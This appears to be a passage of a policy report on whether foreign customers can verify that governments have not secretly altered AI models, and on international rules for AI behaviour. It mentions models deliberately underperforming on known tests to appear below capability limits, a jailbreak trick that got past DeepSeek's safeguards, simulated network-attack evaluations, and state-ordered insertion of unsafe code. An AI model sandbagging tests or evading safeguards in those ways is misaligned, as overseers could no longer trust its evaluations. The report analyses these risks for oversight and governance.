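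A supplier could not easily use this method to prove that a government has not altered its model. Jiralerspong and Bricken suspected from earlier research that a party-aligned feature existed, and they found it in every run. Narrower features, such as one about Taiwan's sovereignty, turned up only in some runs, so failing to find a feature is weak evidence that it is absent. The most useful comparison would be between the same model before and after a suspected government order, but in early trials the method had trouble comparing a model with its own retrained version.

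Outsiders also need the weights, which the makers of Claude and ChatGPT do not publish for their leading models. A government or a large customer could ask to send in an auditor, but everyone else would have to trust the auditor's report.

### Published intentions and records of changes

OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents that set out how their models should behave. These help a customer tell whether an answer is intended or a fault, but they reduce behaviour exposure only if the company follows them.

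OpenAI promises in its *Model Spec* (2025) to be open about significant changes to a model's behaviour, for example those made "due to local laws". It also promises that local versions of its own consumer products will not override its more important rules, "except as it relates to legal compliance". This exception covers changes that a government requires by law, which are the changes that worry a foreign customer. OpenAI encourages, but does not require, other companies that build on its models to follow these principles.

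OpenAI describes its Model Spec as a target, usually up to three months ahead of how its models behave. The Spec covers only the model, while the whole product also includes monitoring and other layers. OpenAI has released test scenarios alongside the Spec, which give outsiders something more definite to check than a promise.

In *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic similarly promises to be open about where Claude's behaviour departs from the company's intentions, for example in the reports it publishes on its models. Shany objects, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, that the constitution explains little about how Anthropic uses it in training. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic reports that Claude scored 94% on a test of political even-handedness, but the company designed the test itself.

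Customers would learn more from a record of changes. OpenAI keeps dated versions of its Model Spec in a public repository, so anyone can see when the wording changed. But the company could change a model without changing the document. A more useful log would list every change to the weights, system prompt and filters, with the date, the reason and the name of any government that requested it. xAI has acknowledged that a software change steered its chatbot Grok towards a particular political topic. Users could have seen from an accurate log when that change was made and why.

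Suppliers could tie each entry to a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the model's file. Changing even one parameter would produce a different code. Customers who download the model can recalculate the code, but those who use a hosted model cannot see which file produced an answer. Some chips can sign a statement of what software they are running, which would help customers of hosted models, though they would have to trust the chipmaker.

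Outsiders would need training records to learn what went into the model before its first release, because logs and fingerprints don't show this. Companies disclose few such records. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* gives DeepSeek a score of zero for explaining how it acquired its data.

### Orders a company may not reveal

A supplier that tells customers about a government order gives them time to test the model or arrange a replacement, but does not stop the order. Anthropic announced the June 2026 order publicly and, as Stanciuc reported, called it disproportionate. Customers would have found out anyway, because two models stopped working. Telling customers matters more when a government orders a change to a model's answers, because the service would appear to work normally.

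A government may also want to keep such an order secret. Under Britain's Investigatory Powers Act, ministers can order a company to maintain the technical ability to give the authorities access to data, and the company may not reveal the order without permission. In February 2025 the Washington Post reported that Apple had received such an order covering encrypted backups worldwide. That month Apple stopped offering its strongest backup encryption to new British users, without confirming that the order existed.

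The United States and China also have secrecy rules. When American companies publish the number of secret national security demands for data they receive, they can use only broad bands, such as 0 to 499. China's intelligence law requires organisations to protect any secrets they learn about intelligence work.

All these powers were written with data and intelligence work in mind, and it is unclear whether any of them would support an order to change a chatbot's political answers. An American company could argue that such an order violated the First Amendment. If the case were secret, the company's foreign customers might not know that the order existed.

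Some companies try to get around secrecy by regularly stating that they have received no secret orders, and plan to drop the statement if one arrives. A government might treat its removal as an illegal disclosure. A customer can ask the supplier, as US agencies may, whether it has changed the model for another government. A signed answer has some value because the supplier risks legal trouble if it lies. But a supplier under a secrecy order might have to refuse to answer, and the customer could not be sure what the refusal meant.

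### Contracts for copies on the customer's site

Customers who want a leading closed model on their own premises now have a partial option. On 1 December 2026, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business, AWS, announced that customers could run Claude in their own data centres. The customer supplies the space and electricity, and AWS supplies and operates the equipment (EconoTimes, *AWS and Anthropic Offer On-Site Claude to Enterprise Customers*, 2026). OpenAI's models are becoming available in the same way (Business Quarter, *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities*, 2026).

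Running Claude on a customer's own premises reduces data exposure, because prompts no longer have to go to an outside data centre. It gives much less protection against interruption of the service or changes to the model. *Claude on-premises* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that customers still depend on AWS and Anthropic. Both are American companies, so a US order could still interrupt the service. *'Sovereignty' Myth-Making in the AI Race* (Yew, Creasey and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) makes a similar point about subscription software in general, which a supplier can update or switch off remotely. Customers can test Claude's answers on site, but hosting the hardware does not by itself let them inspect or retrain the model.

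A careful contract would make it riskier for a supplier to change a model secretly. A hospital in Kraków, for example, could require the supplier to name the exact version, get consent before any update, keep the old version for comparison and let an independent auditor check the model's fingerprint. It could also require the supplier to report any government order it may lawfully disclose.

But they would not bind the US government. If it ordered the companies to stop, the hospital would keep a working model only if its own staff had everything they needed to run the equipment without AWS.

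### What a customer can check now

| Supplier's claim | What a customer can check | What the customer has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody else receives your data | Network traffic from a model on the customer's own computers | For a hosted model, the company and the courts that limit government demands |
| You will not lose access | Whether the customer's own copy works without the supplier | For a hosted model, the home state's restraint |
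| The model has not changed | The fingerprint of a downloaded file | For a hosted model, the company's records |
| The answers have no political slant | The rate of slanted answers on chosen subjects, in chosen languages | That the untested subjects are no worse |
| No government asked for a change | Published laws, orders and court rulings | The company's honesty and its freedom to speak |

The claim that no government has altered a model is the hardest to support, even if customers can download the model, because its developer may have followed an order before releasing it. Independent courts make the claim more believable, since a company that can challenge an order has less reason to obey it quietly. Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon is some evidence that an American company will challenge its government in court. A Chinese company has no comparable public case to cite, so its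 best evidence is a downloadable model that outsiders can test and retrain.

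## What distrust does to international agreement on how AI should behave

Suppliers can reassure foreign customers one at a time, but governments have to agree on common rules for AI. They would have to settle how a model should behave, including whose instructions it should follow and whose values it should reflect when people disagree.

Some rules are easy to agree on, since hardly any government would defend a model that helps a stranger make a nerve agent. A rule that models must be "neutral" is harder because someone has to define the word. The US government's order on AI purchasing treats some ideas about race and sex as ideology, while China's content rules forbid answers that undermine national unity. Indonesian or Brazilian officials who know about both will be suspicious of any definition that either country proposes, even a sensible one.

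Distrust can also draw attention away from warnings about shared dangers. The US government ordered the June 2026 cutoff over a possible hacking risk, but people abroad talked mainly about American control. Stanford FSI reports that cyberattacks, biological threats and rogue AI agents have not been central to debates about AI sovereignty, because many governments see them as remote or less urgent than economic dependence.

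### Four approaches to whose values count

The United States wants other countries to adopt its technology and its rules together. The White House's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), the order that set up the US export programme, aims for American standards and "governance models" to be "adopted worldwide". The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) adds that US diplomats should promote international rules that "reflect American values". That phrase applies to the rules, and the plan's export section mentions security standards but sets no requirement for exported models' output. By November 2026 the Commerce Department had chosen the first 33 export packages, according to 财联社's *美国启动AI出口计划 邀请企业提交海外销售方案* (2026), a Chinese financial news report.

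Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, made the best case for this approach in Delhi in February 2026. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, he offered foreign governments infrastructure they would own and models they could retrain for their own languages "without embedded political orthodoxies". A country that received both would have much less reason to worry about its data or a model's answers. In the same speech, he said the administration would "totally reject global governance of AI".

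Critics object that the plan gives allies little say. Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) argues that the plan treats the rest of the world as a market that either America or China will supply. The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines* describes it as an effort to make other countries dependent on American products. The US government had Anthropic's best models switched off four months after Kratsios promised independence.

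The US government has not ruled out narrower cooperation. Helberg, the under secretary behind Pax Silica, said in June that officials were discussing joint work on "real-world harms" such as cyberattacks and deepfakes but had not decided how to proceed, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026).

*China's Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) argues that countries have the right to choose their own AI technology and that none "should be forced to take sides". In July 2026, China and 28 other countries signed an agreement to found the World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026). By mid-August the organisation had 38 members.

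This approach appeals to governments that don't want Washington or Brussels to define good values for them. Xin, a Chinese scholar quoted in the Henan government's *China's cyber governance stance hailed* (2026), says that work on AI values should address "universal technical risks" without imposing a single ideology. But Chinese models already carry Beijing's positions abroad. The advocacy group Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026) warns that the political restrictions in those models may influence AI systems in other countries. The right to choose also belongs to states, so it doesn't help a user whose own government wants slanted answers.

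The European Union relies on regulation. Its AI Act of 2024 applies to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever the company is based, and requires makers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. Companies sometimes follow an EU rule worldwide because one version is cheaper than two, a pattern known as the Brussels effect. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes Europe's digital policy as an attempt to set global rules in this way.

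EU regulation has the advantage that American, Chinese and European suppliers face the same published requirements and can challenge them in court. But people outside Europe have no vote on those requirements and may see European values as just as partial as American ones. EU law also binds companies more easily than it binds their governments. For example, the Schrems rulings stopped data transfers to the United States but did not change the American surveillance law at issue.

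Middle powers, countries with some influence but no leading AI companies, could act together. Stanford FSI describes a possible "third stack" of open models and varied hardware, which would work only if enough countries agreed on common buying standards and pooled their purchasing power. They could insist that suppliers disclose how they trained a model even if they disagreed about Taiwan or race. The EU and Canada are already looking for ways to bargain together, according to Reiners. The main problem is holding such a group together, because Washington could offer each member a better separate deal, and the first to accept would weaken the rest.

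### What the UN and the Delhi summit agreed

In August 2025 the United Nations set up a panel of scientists to study AI and a forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, for governments to discuss it. The forum first met in Geneva in July 2026, according to *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026). Nothing either body has published appears to limit what a government may do to the models its companies export. Kratsios had already dismissed the forum for its "general atmosphere of fear".

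The Delhi summit's declaration has an unusually broad set of signatories, including the United States, China, the EU, Britain, Iran and Russia. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, lists the declaration's seven pillars, which include access to AI resources, science and skills. None of the seven is about governments altering models, though "secure and trusted AI" comes closest. The declaration is non-binding, which probably helps explain why rivals signed it.

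### Who could test models credibly

A binding agreement would need testers that both sides trusted. CAISI has the expertise, but foreigners have reason to question its purpose. Its tasks under the American action plan include looking for "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' AI systems, and it describes its role as helping to advance American leadership in AI. It released its DeepSeek evaluation in September 2025 with a statement by Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, that "American AI dominates".

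Measurements can be accurate even if other countries distrust their source. CAISI found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models. A laboratory in Singapore could run a similar test to check for a similar gap.

CAISI's political results are easier to dismiss because it counted how often models repeated inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives but reported no matching count for US government narratives. A model that consistently repeated inaccurate US government narratives could still get a perfect score on that test.

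The report on the joint British and American test of Kimi K3 in July 2026 is more measured. UK AISI and CAISI had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi reached step 17 on average, while the strongest American models reached 28.5. They also reported that Kimi beat the previous best open-weight model and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. They called the results preliminary and noted that the network had no active defenders.

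Britain's involvement makes the joint test slightly more credible, since British officials would have to go along with any distortion. But Britain is a close American ally and a founder of Pax Silica. The test's subject probably adds more credibility, because an attack on a test network either works or fails, while people have to judge whether an answer about Taiwan is slanted. The joint test did not cover political answers.

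Washington and Beijing appear never to have backed the same test of an AI model, although China's position paper calls for global standards for assessing the risks of large models. For a joint test, each government could write half the questions. A third country, such as Switzerland, would put all of them to American and Chinese models in several languages, and judges would score the answers without knowing which model wrote them. If the models ranked in about the same order on both sets of questions, neither government could easily blame the test. If each country's models did better on the questions their own government wrote, the size of the difference would show how much the choice of questions mattered.

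### Guaranteed access in return for safety commitments

Stanford FSI's workshop considered a bargain in which the United States would guarantee other countries access to its best models in exchange for safety and security commitments. This seems most workable with countries that have something the United States wants, such as India's data or Brazil's energy. Commitments about catastrophic risks may also win little support where people worry more about AI displacing informal workers.

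So far governments have discussed access without guaranteeing it. G7 leaders talked in June about a "trusted partner" scheme for advanced American models, but Reiners writes that US controls have only tightened since. Also in June, 35 countries signed the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, which supports "trusted AI models". The statement does not define "trusted", promise access or mention state interference.

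Pax Silica covers the AI supply chain, from critical minerals to chips and models. The United States launched it with six other countries in December 2025, and it had 25 signatories by August 2026. The EU joined after France received informal assurances that members would not have to copy American controls on chip exports. It did not get the guaranteed access it had asked for.

Membership may also come with conditions. In August, Reuters described a draft State Department letter telling the 35 signatories of the June statement that they could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The letter did not mention China, and Washington had not yet sent it. The Reuters story, published in The Jerusalem Post as *US to warn partners they cannot join AI coalition*, said Kazakhstan was the only country known to have joined both Pax Silica and the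 Chinese organisation. Any partner that saw the draft would have reason to think its other alliances could affect its access.

A promise of access is believable only if a government would lose more by breaking it than it expected to gain. Suppose, with invented figures, that a cutoff would cost the United States $5 billion in lost exports. Officials might value withholding a model from foreigners at $2 billion in an ordinary month and keep the promise, but value it at $20 billion in an emergency and break it. The customer would then lose the model in the situation the promise was supposed to cover.

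A government's record can make up for some of this, but the American record is weak. The June order came without public warning, and the president can rewrite the executive order that supports the current data agreement with Europe. Stanford FSI concludes that without trust, assurances matter less than the leverage each side has over the other. A country that supplies critical minerals could threaten to withhold them, but perhaps only once, because the buyer would then look for another source.

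A law requiring a fixed notice period before customers are cut off would be harder to reverse than a minister's assurance. Washington could also deposit money abroad to compensate them for a cutoff. Neither would guarantee supply in an emergency, but customers would have time or money to arrange a replacement.

Beijing may soon face similar doubts. Reuters reports that it is considering limits on foreign access to some of China's leading models. Foreign users could keep the weights they had already downloaded but might not get the next version.

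### More national models and common safety rules

If governments cannot rely on promises, they have more reason to build their own models. Doing so reduces the power of any single home state. An order from Washington does less damage if American companies supply a third of the world's models than if they supply nearly all of them, and a slant in one country's models reaches fewer people.

But sovereign AI also means more developers have to follow any common safety rule. If each developer independently had a 98% chance of complying in a given year, the chance that all of them complied would be about 90% with five developers and about 45% with 40. Tanner and colleagues also warn that sovereign AI can split markets and technical standards, and that governments can use it to control their own citizens.

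The calculation overstates the present problem because most national models are too small to pose the dangers that the strongest models do. A rule about hacking ability could apply only above a certain capability level, which would exempt a Swiss translation model. But more developers are reaching that level. UK AISI and CAISI note that completing their simulated attack is no longer limited to a small set of models.

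Altered copies of open-weight models are probably a bigger problem than national programmes. Alibaba's Qwen family alone has more than 300,000 derivative models, and no treaty body could supervise everyone who makes one. A safety rule would have to apply to the original developers before they release the weights.

These effects suggest treating AI models' values and dangerous abilities separately. Countries can tolerate models that differ on politics and history, but a single careless developer could release a tool that harms all of them. *Moving Beyond Competition* (2026), a report from the Bennett School at Cambridge, similarly favours cooperation in particular fields, including cybersecurity, over agreement on broad principles.

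### Limits on dangerous abilities

A rule about dangerous abilities could require a company to show adequate safeguards before its models exceed a set limit. A limit on hacking ability, for example, would not require anyone to define good values.

Foreign governments would still have reasons to doubt the limits. If the limits came from the country with the strongest models, its rivals could see them as a way to preserve that lead. Other governments would probably want American and Chinese companies to take part on equal terms and the limits to cover models that companies use only internally or build for the US military. If CAISI alone judged whether the safeguards were adequate, governments that distrust CAISI would also distrust its decisions.

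They would also need to check that companies kept to the limits. Outside testers would have to write new tasks for each round, because a company that knew the tasks in advance could train its model to do badly on them and appear to be under the limit.

The most persuasive evidence would be a company reaching a limit and stopping, even though stopping hurt its business. A delayed release that let a competitor take customers would be harder to fake than a signed pledge.

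### A rule against secret changes to exported models

Governments could also leave values alone and agree only to stop changing exported models in secret. Both rivals have made statements that support such a rule. In China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), Beijing opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion or intervene in other countries' affairs, and Kratsios promised models free of political orthodoxies. A short version might read:

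1. A state shall not order, pay or pressure a developer to change how a model behaves for users in other countries unless the developer publishes a notice by the day the change takes effect.
2. The notice shall name the state, the legal power it used, the subjects affected, and whether the change is to training, standing instructions or filters.
3. The developer may withhold technical details for up to 90 days if they would help someone build a weapon or attack a computer system. It shall still publish the rest of the notice.
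4. Clause 3 does not apply to changes in answers about politics, history, law or territory.
5. A state shall not punish a developer for publishing a notice.

The rule would work better in some cases than in others.

| What the state does | Result under the rule |
|---|---|
| Has a company block requests for code that exploits software flaws | Allowed with a notice; the details can wait 90 days |
| Has a company present the state's claim to a disputed reef as settled, and cites national security | Allowed only with a full notice on the first day |
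| Enforces published content rules at home, and a company exports the model it trained to meet them | Allowed, but foreign users must get a notice |
| Has an intelligence agency make a model write unsafe code for a rival's power company | Prohibited if secret, but hard to detect |
| Fills the web with favourable articles that developers later use for training | Not covered, because the state has not approached a developer |

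China's content rules would therefore remain lawful, as would slanted answers about Taiwan. The rule would only warn users, which is less than many critics of Chinese models want. A stricter rule would bring back the argument about which answers are correct.

National security exceptions could make the rule meaningless. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the main treaty on trade in goods, lets a country take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain situations. The United States has long argued that outside judges cannot review such a decision. If this rule used similar wording, a government could declare the disputed reef a security matter and keep the change secret. Clauses 3 and 4 prevent this by limiting the exception to particular subjects and a fixed period, whatever reason the government gives.

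The same limits would make governments reluctant to sign an agreement. Washington and Beijing would probably both refuse to let outsiders see a classified order, and an intelligence agency that wanted to plant unsafe code would do so secretly. Outsiders would have to rely on leaks and model tests to discover a breach.

Importing countries could get part of the benefit without a treaty. US agencies may already ask suppliers about changes made for other governments, and a group of middle powers could put the same question in all their contracts. Those contracts could let customers leave without penalty if a supplier refused to answer. A secrecy order might still keep the supplier silent, but it would lose sales as a result, and its home state would have to weigh that loss before issuing the order.
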